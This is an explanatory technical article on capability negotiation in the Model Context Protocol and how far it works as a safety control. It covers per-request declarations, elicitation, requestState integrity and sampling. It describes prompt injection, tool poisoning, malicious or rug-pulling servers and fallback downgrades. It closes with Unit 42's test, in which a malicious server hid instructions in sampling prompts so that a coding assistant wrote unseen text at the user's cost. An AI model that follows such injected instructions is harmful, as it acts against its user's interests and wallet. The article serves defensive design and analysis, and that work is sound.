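# Capability negotiation between AI agents and tool servers as a safety control

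## Hosts, clients, servers and two meanings of capability

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which AI applications use external tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to act on that text to read a file or query a database. MCP defines the format of the messages between the AI application and the software that provides the tools and data. The protocol includes capability negotiation, in which the two sides learn which versions and optional features they may use with each other. An application can turn a feature off by not declaring it, so negotiation could serve as a safety control. How much safety it can provide depends on who checks the declarations and whether they affect access at all.

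No other protocol for connecting models to tools offers a better test case than MCP, because so much software now uses it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services and warned that its spread had outpaced its security model. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed one billion downloads in total. Download counts do not measure users, because an automated build can fetch the same library many times a day. Anthropic's figures are a better sign of ordinary use. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the company's directory for Claude lists over 950 servers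 and that millions of people use them every day. Anthropic also lists its competitors' products ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as adopters, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

Each revision of the specification is named by date. The current one, 2026-07-28, removed the opening handshake that older accounts of MCP begin with (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The maintainers plan the next revision for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

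### The three roles

The host is the application the user runs. It contains the model's context (the text the model reads before producing its next output), the user interface and one or more clients. A client is the part of the host that exchanges protocol messages with one server. A server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to clients.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture guide uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server that handles local files. Despite the name, a server can run on the user's own machine. The file server is a local program that the host starts and communicates with through standard input and output, while Sentry's server runs on Sentry's platform and the client reaches it over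 HTTP.

People often say "MCP client" when they mean the host, which is the whole application. The difference matters for safety because the client handles messages, while the host decides which servers to connect to, what to show the model and when to ask the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, which should pass each server only what it needs. Sentry's server has no channel to the file server, but both feed the same model, so text from one can still influence what the model requests from the other.

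### One tool call, from request to answer

Suppose the user of such an editor asks for a summary of the meeting notes in a folder.

1. Before the user types anything, the client for the file server sends a request named `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal account of the arguments the tool takes.
2. The host merges the lists from all its servers and puts them into the model's context.
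3. The user's request joins them there. The model responds with the name of a tool and some arguments, in this case a tool that reads files and the path of the notes.
4. The host intercepts this output. It may show a permission prompt, a question to the user about whether the action may go ahead. It then hands the call to the client for the file server.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and the client's declared capabilities.
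6. The server checks the request, opens the file with whatever authority it has, and returns the contents.
7. The host adds the contents to the model's context, and the model either writes the summary or calls another tool.

The text in the context therefore comes from at least three authors. The server's developer wrote the tool descriptions, the user wrote the request, and anyone who has ever had access to the folder could have written the notes. Error messages also enter the context, since clients SHOULD pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct itself. The details vary by host because, under MCP, each application decides how to manage context. A tool result can carry the same output in several forms, and the maintainers admitted on the Model Context Protocol blog in August 2026 that a server's developer cannot know which of them a given client will show the model.

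The model reads all of this as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell an instruction from a quotation. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text from an untrusted source, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that anyone who can write into a field the model reads can influence its decisions without changing the software that carries them out. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) lists documents, emails and tool output as routes for such text. When the text is in a tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) stresses that tool names, descriptions and schemas reach the model at step 2, before any tool has run and before the host has any action to ask the user about.

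### A feature or a key

In MCP, a declared capability is a statement by a client or server that it supports an optional protocol feature. For example, a client that can pass a server's questions on to the user, which MCP calls elicitation, lists `elicitation` among the capabilities it sends with a request. A server that offers tools lists `tools`. Neither entry refers to a particular file, account or record.

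Computer security has long used "capability" to mean something different, an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to act on it. A program can use the object only if it holds the reference. Capsicum, a security framework in the FreeBSD operating system, works this way. A program that enters Capsicum's restricted mode loses the permissions that normally come with its user's account. It keeps only the file descriptors it already holds, which are references to open files that the operating system tracks. If the program holds a descriptor for the meeting notes, it can read them, but it cannot open the payroll file in the next folder by supplying that file's name.

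Most programs do not run under such a regime. When they request a file by name, the operating system decides whether to allow access based on the account they run under. This is called ambient authority. A local file server that a user installs in the ordinary way can usually open any file the user can, regardless of what the server declares.

The security meaning appears once in MCP's own documents. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, or handle, that the model passes back later. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that when a server authenticates its callers, this handle "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use the basket. A server that does not authenticate callers cannot make this check, so anyone who has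 the handle can use the basket. The handle then works like a capability in the security sense, so *Tools* advises developers to make it hard to guess and to let it expire.

Declaring a feature does not grant authority, meaning the power to act on a resource. When a server declares `tools`, the client may send `tools/call` requests, but the server still applies its own access rules to each one. When a client declares `elicitation`, the server may ask the user something, but the user may refuse. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) treats authorization as a separate framework for servers reached over HTTP, where the client presents an access token. Local servers take their credentials from the environment in which they run. According to the NSA, MCP has no means of exchanging role-based permissions when the two sides first connect. They therefore cannot use negotiation to agree on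 read-only access to a database.

If the client has not declared elicitation, the server must not rely on it, and if it cannot do the job otherwise, it must return an error (`-32021`) that lists what is missing. Withholding the declaration is somewhat useful as a safety control, because each kind of request gives a server a way to reach the user or the model. It does not change which files and accounts the server can access.

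### What a written MUST can do

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* uses the same keywords for obligations as Internet standards do. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something that a developer may leave out for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks a free choice. The words have these meanings only in capitals, but the current overview of the protocol has a lower-case "must" in the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The corresponding rule on the tools page uses capitals but is weaker: there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. A host could therefore still conform if its developers had a considered reason for never asking the user.

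A MUST in the specification is an instruction to developers who intend to follow it. It constrains a malicious party only if the other side checks compliance. Servers MUST validate their inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs, but the client cannot check any of this because it happens inside the server. By contrast, every request MUST state its protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the server can see when either is missing and MUST reject the request. The maintainers have worded some rules with this limit in mind. Roots, a deprecated feature, let a client suggest the directories a server should work in. Servers SHOULD respect that list, and the maintainers explain in the Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* that they did not write "MUST enforce" because servers run code the client cannot control. The overview also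 states, about consent, privacy and tool safety in general, that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

### The test for protocol-layer enforcement

The contrast between those rules suggests a test for any safety property. The protocol layer can enforce the property if an honest client, server or gateway can detect and refuse a breach from the messages and credentials alone. (A gateway is a program that sits between clients and servers and inspects the traffic.) The protocol layer cannot enforce the property if detecting a breach requires judging what a text means or what a party intends.

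| Breach | What the honest party has to go on | Can it refuse on that basis? |
|---|---|---|
| A request lacks the protocol version | A missing field | Yes |
| A server sends a question for the user to a client that did not declare elicitation | The client's own declaration | Yes |
| A caller asks for a record that its token does not cover | The token and the server's access rules | Yes |
| A tool described as read-only deletes files | A description, a valid call and a plausible result | No |
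| A document contains instructions aimed at the model | A well-formed result | No |

A "yes" means that a check is possible, though some products may not make it. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) similarly distinguishes weaknesses in the specification, which affect every compliant implementation, from bugs in particular servers, which their developers can patch. For example, a server that accepts a token it should refuse has a bug, but the specification does not forbid a client from passing on a poisoned document.

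A "no" does not mean that the breach is unstoppable. An operating system can deny the supposedly read-only tool permission to delete anything, without understanding the tool's description. This defence is not part of MCP, though, so somebody has to set it up separately. Gateways have the same limitation as clients. Since the July revision, HTTP requests carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can block a named tool without opening the message. But it cannot inspect the intent behind a message, as Gaire and colleagues observe of conventional firewalls.

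### Who might be at fault

A malicious server can misdescribe its tools, return hostile text and keep any data that the model sends it in arguments. It can also behave well until the user approves it, then change its behavior. *MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP does not require developers to sign tool descriptions or pin them to a version. The NSA found that users often receive no new request for consent when a server they already trust changes what it does.

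An honest server can also return hostile data. A mail server that accurately delivers an email containing an injection is working correctly. This is the hardest case for the test because every message is valid, every credential is genuine, and the only problem is the meaning of some text in the email. The specification directs servers to sanitize their outputs, but a mail server cannot remove every sentence that a model might follow as an instruction and still deliver people's mail.

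The protocol handles a malicious client better. A server can require a token and refuse a caller whose token is missing, expired or too narrow in scope. It should ignore the name the client gives, because the protocol does not verify it. The server cannot distinguish a stolen token from one used by its owner until somebody revokes it. When a client returns an answer to a question meant for the user, the server also cannot tell whether any user saw the question.

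A careless user may also approve prompts without reading them or grant more authority than the task needs. The NSA gives the example of a server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the server access to all their public and private repositories. Its authority was legitimate but far wider than the job required, so injected text could turn it into a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

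These faults combine because users routinely mix tools from several servers. One tool may bring in hostile text, a second may read private files and a third may send data out, though none is dangerous alone. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog concluded that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. Each client handles one connection, and each server receives only its own calls. Only the host has access to the whole session, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues call it the last programmable control point before a tool runs.

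## How clients and servers declare what they support

Through revision 2025-11-25, an MCP client and server declared their supported optional features once, at the start of a connection. Since revision 2026-07-28, the client repeats its declaration in every request. The change affects what a server may request from the user and what it can check when a request arrives.

### The three-message handshake

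Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), the old exchange went as follows.

1. The client sent an `initialize` request. It contained the protocol version the client wanted to use, the client's declared capabilities, and its name and version number.
2. The server replied with a protocol version, its own declared capabilities and its own name. It could add instructions in ordinary language about how to use it.
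3. The client sent an `initialized` notice, and ordinary requests could begin.

The client and server each declared which features they supported, and each was supposed to use only what the other had declared. A client could declare roots, sampling and elicitation, while a server could declare tools, prompt templates and readable resources. They negotiated only the protocol version. If the server did not support the version the client proposed, it had to name one that it did support, and the client was supposed to disconnect if it could not use that version.

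The rule against using undeclared features became stricter over time. In the first revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024), both parties SHOULD use only the features they had negotiated. A server could therefore send a sampling request (a request for the client's model to produce text) to a client that had not declared sampling and still conform, if the server's developers had a considered reason. By the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the SHOULD had become a MUST, and the November revision kept that wording.

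Under the November revision, a client could return a general error code to refuse a request for a feature it had not declared. For example, a client without roots was supposed to answer a request for them with `-32601`, which means "method not found". A server had no general error for telling a client that a call needed a capability the client lacked. *Lifecycle* told developers to prepare for a failure to agree on required capabilities, but its only example error was for an unsupported version.

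A declaration lasted for one session, and session length varied by client. Over HTTP, the server could issue a session identifier that the client attached to each later request. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, reported that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, as Claude.ai did until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page. A declaration of elicitation could therefore cover a single call or a whole working day, and in a desktop program it remained in force even when nobody was at the keyboard.

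### Why the maintainers removed the handshake

The maintainers ended the handshake to make servers cheaper and more reliable to run at scale. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed the change as SEP-2575, a Specification Enhancement Proposal. A popular service runs many copies of the same server, and a load balancer sends each request to one of them. The handshake left its result in one copy's memory, so later requests had to reach that copy unless all the copies shared a session store. If the copy crashed, the client had to start again.

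Hefner and Roth considered keeping the handshake as an option but rejected this because every client and server would then have had to maintain two ways of working. They discuss security in only a few sentences, requiring servers to authenticate and authorize each request separately because there is no longer an opening exchange. They raise no other security concerns. Alexander's proposal, SEP-2567, completed the change by removing the session.

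### A declaration in every request

A request under the current revision carries its own metadata. Here a client asks a server to run a tool that deletes files:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": { "paths": ["draft1.txt", "draft2.txt", "draft3.txt"] },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
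      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A request must include both entries under `_meta`. If either is missing, the server rejects the request with error code `-32602`. Hefner and Roth wanted to require the client's name as well, but the final text only recommends it. Some published examples are misleading about which fields are required. The sample request in the Model Context Protocol project's July release announcement has the client's name in its metadata but neither required field, so a conforming server would have to reject it.

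Under the Model Context Protocol overview, a server MUST NOT rely on earlier requests over the same connection to establish the protocol version, the client's capabilities or the client's identity. If a client declares elicitation in one request and sends an empty list of capabilities in the next, the server must treat the client as supporting no optional features for the second request. The rule also covers local servers. The host may send requests from several unrelated conversations to the same local process, so the server cannot tell from an open connection who is making a request or why.

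A host can use this to match its declarations to the situation. It could declare elicitation for a call that a user has just started and omit it for a call from an overnight job, when nobody is there to answer. The handshake did not allow this, because one declaration applied to the whole session.

Servers state their capabilities in reply to a `server/discover` request, rather than repeating them as clients do. Every server MUST implement this request, but clients don't have to send it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery*, the reply lists the versions and capabilities the server supports, and it may include instructions for the model. A client can skip this step and send its call directly. If the server does not support the version used, it returns the error `-32022` with a list of versions it does support, and the client can pick one and try again. Discovery is mainly useful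 for a host to show the user what a server offers, or for a client to check whether it has reached an older server.

Model Context Protocol's *Capabilities* guide explains that the official C# SDK automatically declares a server's `tools` capability when a developer registers a tool. Developers set the client's capabilities themselves. The guide also advises them to check the other side's declaration before using an optional feature. A server's developer can forget that check, so it helps that the client can also refuse the request.

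The end of sessions also changed how servers list their tools. Previously, a database server could offer one tool for connecting, then add tools for running queries once the model had used it. Alexander's proposal forbids this. The list may still depend on the caller's credentials and change over time, but it may not vary by connection or as a side effect of another call. The database server must now list its query tools from the start and refuse any query without a valid connection identifier. A host that reviews the list therefore sees tools that a server might previously have revealed only partway through a task.

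### Questions in the middle of a call

A server sometimes needs something before it can finish a call, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. In older MCP revisions, the server kept the call open and sent the client a request of its own. The current revision forbids this and requires the server to end the call with a list of what it needs. The client can then repeat the call with the answers. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes this procedure.

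1. The client sends a call, with its declared capabilities in the metadata.
2. The server finds that it needs more. If the client has declared the relevant feature, the server returns a result of type `input_required`. The result holds the questions, in a field named `inputRequests`, or a string named `requestState` that records how far the server has got, or both.
3. The client collects the answers from the user, the model or its own settings.
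4. The client sends the original call again under a new request number. It adds its answers in `inputResponses` and returns `requestState` exactly as it received it.
5. The server checks what has come back, then either finishes the job or asks for more.

A server may ask the user a question in response to only three calls: `tools/call`, `resources/read` and `prompts/get`. It may not, for example, respond to a request for its list of tools with a question. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (SEP-2322; Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal behind this pattern, also allowed questions during a fourth call, which fetched the results of long-running tasks. The final text omits that call because the maintainers moved tasks out of the core protocol.

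A server MUST NOT ask a client any kind of question that the client has not declared support for. If the server cannot proceed without asking one, it returns the `-32021` error. Hefner and Roth's proposal numbers this error `-32003`, but the maintainers changed the number before release, so developers who worked from the proposal will have the wrong code. The old number is now in a range of codes that receivers are not allowed to give any fixed meaning.

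A client can also enforce the ban by checking each request for input against the capabilities it just declared. It does not have to answer a request it never agreed to receive, because servers MUST NOT assume that a client will supply the input or retry the call. Both client and server can therefore enforce this rule at the protocol layer, which is true of few rules in MCP.

Under revision 2025-11-25, a server could use a separate stream to send requests unrelated to anything the client had asked for. Model Context Protocol's SEP-2260, *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, prohibited this. The maintainers made the change partly for safety, because a client can judge a request for information better when it knows what the information is for. The change broke almost nothing. A scan of GitHub found one project that relied on the old behavior, a contrived example by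 the proposal's author.

When the maintainers announced the release candidate in May 2026, they promised that "a user is never prompted out of nowhere" and that every question goes back to something the user "(or their agent)" started (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Including the agent weakens the promise considerably. If injected text leads the model to call a tool, the server's question belongs to a genuine client request, but the user may still have no idea where it came from.

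The protocol also sets no limit on the number of rounds, so a server may keep returning `input_required` until it receives the input it is seeking. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) advises servers to count the rounds and stop at a sensible number. A malicious server can ignore this advice, so the host needs its own limit.

### Protecting the server's notes

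The retry may reach a different copy of the server, with no record of the original call. `requestState` solves this by letting the server send the state it needs to the client, which returns it with the retry. The client MUST NOT read or change this state, but the server cannot enforce that rule, so it MUST treat the returned state as though an attacker had written it.

If the notes affect authorization, access to resources or the logic of the operation, the server MUST protect their integrity and reject any that fail the integrity check. It can use, for example, an HMAC, which is a check value that only someone with the server's secret key can compute, or authenticated encryption, which detects changes and also hides the contents. A server may omit the protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request.

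Integrity alone does not stop someone from reusing genuine notes in the wrong place. The specification therefore recommends that the server put three more items inside the protected string and check them on return:

- the identity of the authenticated caller, so that nobody else can use the notes;
- a short expiry time;
- an identifier for the original request, such as the method's name and a digest (a short fingerprint) of its important arguments.

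These are SHOULD-level recommendations, and even together they do not guarantee that a client uses the notes only once, because it could send the same valid string twice before it expires. A server that needs single use MUST keep a record of what it has accepted. This brings back some of the shared storage that the redesign was supposed to avoid, but only for operations that need single use.

The final rules on integrity are stricter than those Roth and colleagues proposed, which said that servers SHOULD encrypt the notes if tampering was a concern. But the final text only recommends binding the notes to a user, which the proposal made a MUST whenever the notes held data specific to one user.

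The May announcement shows how easily a developer could get this wrong. In its example, a server asks for permission to delete three files and encodes its notes in Base64, which anyone can reverse. The notes contain a step number and the list of files but no check value. Körbächer uses a similar case to explain that a client could change the files or the step number, and the server would resume as if the user had already agreed to the deletion. The server has to prevent this because no other party can verify what it originally wrote.

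Körbächer also points out that if holding the string is enough to resume a privileged operation, the string works as a bearer capability, which is a capability (in the computer-security sense) that anyone who holds it can use. Careless handling of `requestState` can create one.

### Asking before deleting three files

Suppose the `delete_files` tool in the request above requires the user's confirmation. Two clients call it with the same arguments and access rights. One declares support for elicitation, and the other sends an empty list of capabilities.

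If the client declares elicitation, the server first checks that the caller is allowed to delete the files. It then returns `input_required` with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a protected string that records the caller, an expiry time and a digest of the three paths. This response ends the call without deleting the files. The host shows the question to the user. If the user agrees, the client repeats the call with the answer and the string, and the server verifies the string before it deletes anything. If the user declines, the client can send the refusal to the server or send nothing further.

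The server cannot ask its question through the client with the empty list, so it deletes nothing and returns `-32021`, naming elicitation as the missing capability. The host can then tell the user that this tool needs an application that can pass on questions.

The server refuses only if its developer has treated confirmation as necessary, because the error applies only when the server cannot process the request without the missing capability. Another developer might treat the question as optional and have the server delete the files immediately when the client cannot pass the question on, which would break no rule on capabilities. A host that withholds elicitation to protect its user from intrusive questions could therefore lose a safeguard. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal for destructive operations, but the protocol cannot require one because it does not identify which operations are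 destructive.

| What goes wrong | Who can refuse | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool requires confirmation and the client has not declared elicitation | Server | The declaration in the request |
| The server sends the question to that client anyway | Client | Its own declaration |
| The client alters the protected string | Server | The failed integrity check |
| The client attaches a user's "yes" to a call for other files | Server, if it stored a digest of the paths | The mismatch |
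| The client answers "yes" without asking anyone | Nobody | Every message is valid |
| The server deletes the files without asking | Nobody | Every message is valid |

The server can prove that it issued the string and which files the question concerned, but not that a person answered. The integrity rules protect the server from a client that alters the string, but the user still depends on the host to show the question and report the answer truthfully.

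### Extensions

Developers can add features outside the core protocol, called extensions, and clients and servers declare them in the same way. Each party lists the extensions it supports in a field of its capabilities, under names such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/ui`. That name belongs to MCP Apps, an official extension that lets a server supply small interactive pages for the host to display in an isolated frame. Independent developers use names that begin with their own domain. Each entry can hold settings, such as the page formats the host accepts.

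Under Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility*, a party whose counterpart lacks an extension MUST either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. Either choice is safe for a display feature. But if an extension added a protection, such as a second approval for payments, a server that fell back would take the payment without the second approval, while one that rejected the request would not take the payment. The specification leaves the choice open, though each extension SHOULD document its expected fallback, so anyone designing a protective extension would need to specify rejection.

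The core rules stop a server from forcing an unfamiliar kind of result on a client. Every result now includes its type, and a client MUST treat a type it does not recognize as invalid. Extensions may add types, but only those the parties have advertised count as supported.

The official Tasks extension handles long-running work. Once a client advertises support for it, the server decides which calls to run in the background and gives the client an identifier for each. An experimental version in the previous revision also had a command for listing tasks, but the maintainers removed it because, with sessions gone, a server could not safely restrict the list to the caller's own tasks.

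### Falling back to older revisions

The specification calls versions with the handshake "legacy" and those with metadata in each request "modern". Software can support both. A server that does so applies the legacy rules when a client opens with an `initialize` request and the modern rules when it opens with a request that has modern metadata. The server can serve both kinds of client at once.

The client has to find out which kind of server it has reached. For a local server, it sends `server/discover`. If it receives a valid answer or an error that only a modern server would return, it continues under the new rules. If it receives any other error or no reply, it tries `initialize`. Over HTTP, the client sends an ordinary modern request. If the server rejects it, the client checks the body of the reply for a modern error before falling back.

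A client that supports only the new revision should fail when it meets an old server, but the server might instead carry out the client's call under its own rules, because both generations have a method named `tools/call`. It could, for example, delete files without reading the capabilities in the metadata. The specification recommends that such clients send `server/discover` first to local servers, so that they detect the mismatch before making a call with consequences.

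A client built with the official TypeScript SDK can support both the old and modern protocol rules. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains that the client decides which rules apply to a connection once, when it connects. Automatic detection is off by default, so updating the library does not by itself give an application the new behaviour. The opening probe carries modern metadata even when the client ends up using the old rules, so a gateway can misread the traffic. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* warns that tools that classify traffic must not treat this metadata as proof of a modern connection.

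Several guarantees hold only when both sides use the new revision.

| Property | Both sides on 2026-07-28 | Connection under 2025-11-25 |
|---|---|---|
| When the client's declaration applies | To one request | To the whole session |
| When a server may ask for input | Only in reply to one of three calls | Also on a separate stream, unconnected to any call |
| Server's error when the client lacks a capability the call needs | `-32021`, with a list | No general code |
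| Tool list independent of the connection | Required | Not required |
| Use of undeclared features | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Fallback also lets the server influence which rules apply. A client that supports both generations treats a local server as old if the server returns an unfamiliar error or does not answer, and a malicious server can do either on purpose. The older rules would then let it send requests to the client whenever it chose. The client could still refuse features it had not declared, and SEP-2260 recommends that clients reject unconnected requests with an error. But a host that relies on the newer guarantees should turn fallback off for servers it does not trust, and accept that some older ones will stop working.

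### What the change does for safety

The clearest gain is that a server no longer has to store anything between requests to apply the rules on capabilities. Each request includes the client's declaration, so any copy of the server can check it, as can a gateway that reads the whole message. An investigator can also use a log of individual requests to tell whether a server asked for something the client had not offered. Under the handshake, the investigator would also have needed the opening exchange and had to match it to the right session.

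The redesign probably did more for safety by making it easier for servers to ask users questions. Roth and colleagues reported that many remote servers had not adopted elicitation, or could not, because it required holding connections open and sharing state. Supabase, which hosts databases, had wanted the feature but ran its MCP server without sessions. Inian Parameshwaran, its head of product, said in the July announcement that the new pattern lets its tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. Such a confirmation protects people only if servers offer it, and the redesign, though made for scaling, removed one obstacle to doing so.

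The main burden falls on server developers. When a server kept an unfinished call in its own memory, the client could not tamper with the record. Now the record can pass through the client, so the developer must get the integrity check, the expiry time and the link to the original request right. The protocol requires only the integrity check, and it gives clients no way to see whether the server performs it. Developers also have to do more than rename fields. Körbächer notes that code which used to pause for an answer now starts again from the top on each retry. A tool that took an irreversible step before asking its question could take that step twice.

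The client and server also no longer have to hear from each other before work begins. A client may now send a tool call, with private data in its arguments, to a server whose capabilities it has never looked up. The loss is small, because nobody verified the old declarations either, and a careful client can still call `server/discover` first.

How much a user gains depends on the host. A host has a control that the handshake could not provide if it declares elicitation only when somebody is present and turns off fallback where it relies on the new rules. Sending the same full list with every request gives the server no more information than a single declaration at launch would.

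## Sampling: servers asking for the client's model

A client that declares `sampling` lets servers request output from the user's language model. The file server from the earlier example could use this to offer a tool that summarizes meeting notes. The server can open the notes but has no model of its own, so it sends the text and a prompt to the client, which runs them through the user's model and returns the summary. The maintainers deprecated sampling in revision 2026-07-28, although it still works.

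With sampling, the server writes the prompt, whereas in an ordinary tool call the host decides when to run the model and what to show it. Much of the debate concerns how well the host supervises the server's prompt and the model's answer.

### What the server sends and what it gets back

A sampling request, which is now sent inside a multi round-trip request, contains a list of messages. Each message has the role of user or assistant and contains text, an image or audio. The server writes all the messages, including those with the user role. It must also set `maxTokens`, which limits the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

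The server cannot pick the model itself, because the client may use a different provider. Instead, it can rate the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1 and suggest models by name. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), a server suggests a Claude model, and a client that has no Claude models uses one of Google's Gemini models instead. The client is similarly free to depart from most of what the server requests.

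| Part of the request | What the client may do with it |
|---|---|
| Messages | Let the user edit or reject them |
| System prompt (general instructions for the model) | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| Suggested models | Choose another, though it SHOULD respect the suggestion |
| Temperature (how random the output is) and stop sequences | Change or ignore them |
| Request to include context from servers | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
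| `maxTokens` | It MUST respect the limit |

The client returns the answer, the name of the model and, if known, the reason the model stopped. The server cannot check any of this, so it cannot tell whether the named model wrote the answer or the user rewrote it during review.

If the user refuses, the client can abandon the call. Under the November 2025 revision, the client was supposed to return an error indicating that the user had rejected the request. A server on the current revision may receive no response, in which case it cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost connection.

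The client's side pays for the completion, through the user's or the host's account with a model provider. The server's developer doesn't need an account, which was much of the feature's appeal. `maxTokens` does little to protect the payer, because the server chooses the value and can send more requests. The specification recommends that clients limit the rate of requests but doesn't suggest a specific limit.

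### Why human review is only a recommendation

The Model Context Protocol specification has said since its first revision, in November 2024, that a human SHOULD always be able to deny sampling requests. Applications SHOULD also let users view and edit the prompt before it goes to the model, and view the answer before it goes to the server. Users can then spot instructions in the prompt that are unrelated to their task, and have a chance to stop private information in the answer from reaching the server.

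The maintainers do not explain why they chose SHOULD, but the protocol leaves the interface design to each application and "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A MUST would also have been impossible to check, since the server cannot tell whether anyone saw the prompt. The review mainly protects the user from the server, so a malicious server would have no reason to report a host that skipped the review.

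Review also takes time. The specification illustrates sampling with a question about the weather in Paris and London, and its diagram has the user approve four steps before the answer is finished. In *Beyond Tools and Resources*, Kevin Rohan Vaz, an engineer at the software company SmartBear, lists this delay among the obstacles to adoption. A host that followed the advice exactly could train its users to approve steps without reading them. Developers could also skip the advice and still conform to the specification if, for example, they set a strict spending limit instead.

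### Adding tools to sampling

Two of those four approvals exist only because the weather question uses tools. Originally, a server could ask the client's model only for a completion. If it wanted the model to call tools, it had to describe them in the prompt and parse the reply itself. Chafik (2025), in *Sampling With Tools*, proposed proper support as SEP-1577, and the maintainers included it in revision 2025-11-25. It works as a loop:

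1. The server sends its messages along with definitions of one or more tools, such as one that looks up the weather.
2. The client's model responds with the names of the tools it wants to call and the arguments.
3. The client passes this to the server, ideally after the user has approved it.
4. The server runs the tools itself, then sends a new sampling request containing the conversation so far and the results.
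5. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the server stops. The server can forbid further tool calls in the last round to force an answer.

Chafik described this as letting servers run their own agents "using the client's tokens", under the user's supervision. Because the server resends the history each round, the total number of tokens the model reads grows faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 in the first round and 10,000 in the tenth, for a total of 55,000 over the ten rounds. Both parties SHOULD limit the number of rounds, but the specification again sets no maximum.

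A server MUST NOT send sampling requests that include tools unless the client has declared `sampling.tools`. The client can enforce this rule because it can see the tool definitions in the request. It can therefore choose whether to offer only plain completions or support the whole tool-use loop.

The loop does not by itself let a server use other servers' tools, because each server runs only the tools it has. But the current revision clarifies that the tool definitions in a sampling request need not match any tool the server has registered. A host may therefore first see these tools in a sampling request, even if it has reviewed the server's `tools/list` reply.

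Chafik also considered letting users lend tools from other servers to a sampling request, but left this out of the proposal. In his example, a user approves a Gmail tool by mistake, and the requesting server gains access to private emails through the model's answers. A host could still build this feature without changing the protocol, and he suggested that it might need an automatic classifier to prevent leaks.

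### The retreat from shared context

An older field, `includeContext`, carried a similar risk. A server could set it to `thisServer` to have the client add context from that server's own connection, or to `allServers` to add context from every connected server. Because the model's answer goes back to the server that requested it, a summary written for the file server with `allServers` set could contain details from the user's mail server, despite MCP's principle that servers should not see into one another.

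The client could always ignore the field, for example, according to the specification, to avoid sharing sensitive information with a server. Chafik's main argument against the field in his proposal, however, was that nobody had clearly defined what "context" covered. That made sampling hard to implement in full, and he thought it might have discouraged client developers from supporting the feature.

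Revision 2025-11-25 tied both values to a separate capability, `sampling.context`, and discouraged servers from using them. A server SHOULD NOT use the values with a client that has not declared the capability, which is a weaker rule than the MUST NOT for tools. An early version of Chafik's proposal required an error in both cases, but he struck out the requirement for context.

The maintainers called the values "soft-deprecated" until SEP-2596, their Model Context Protocol policy on retiring features, made the deprecation formal. They will remove both values no later than sampling itself. This will probably have little practical effect, because "almost no client declares" the `sampling.context` capability, according to *Sampling and roots*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for its official Python library. The default value is `none`, so a server that omits the field gets no extra context.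 However, the sample request in the current specification still sets the field to `thisServer`, so developers who copy it will not get that default.

### What Unit 42 demonstrated

The most detailed public test of sampling comes from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers tested a widely used coding assistant, which they did not name because other products might have the same weakness. They assumed that the host, client and model worked correctly and that the user had connected a malicious server. Their server offered a working code summarizer but also added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent through sampling.

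In the first demonstration, the model wrote about 1,000 extra words along with the summary, at the user's expense. The user saw only the summary because the assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it. The full text appeared only in the server's raw console output. Unit 42 cautioned that other hosts may display the whole answer or warn about hidden content. The specification recommends that the user review the full prompt and the full answer, but that check was missing here. A token cap suited to the task would have limited the loss even without that review.

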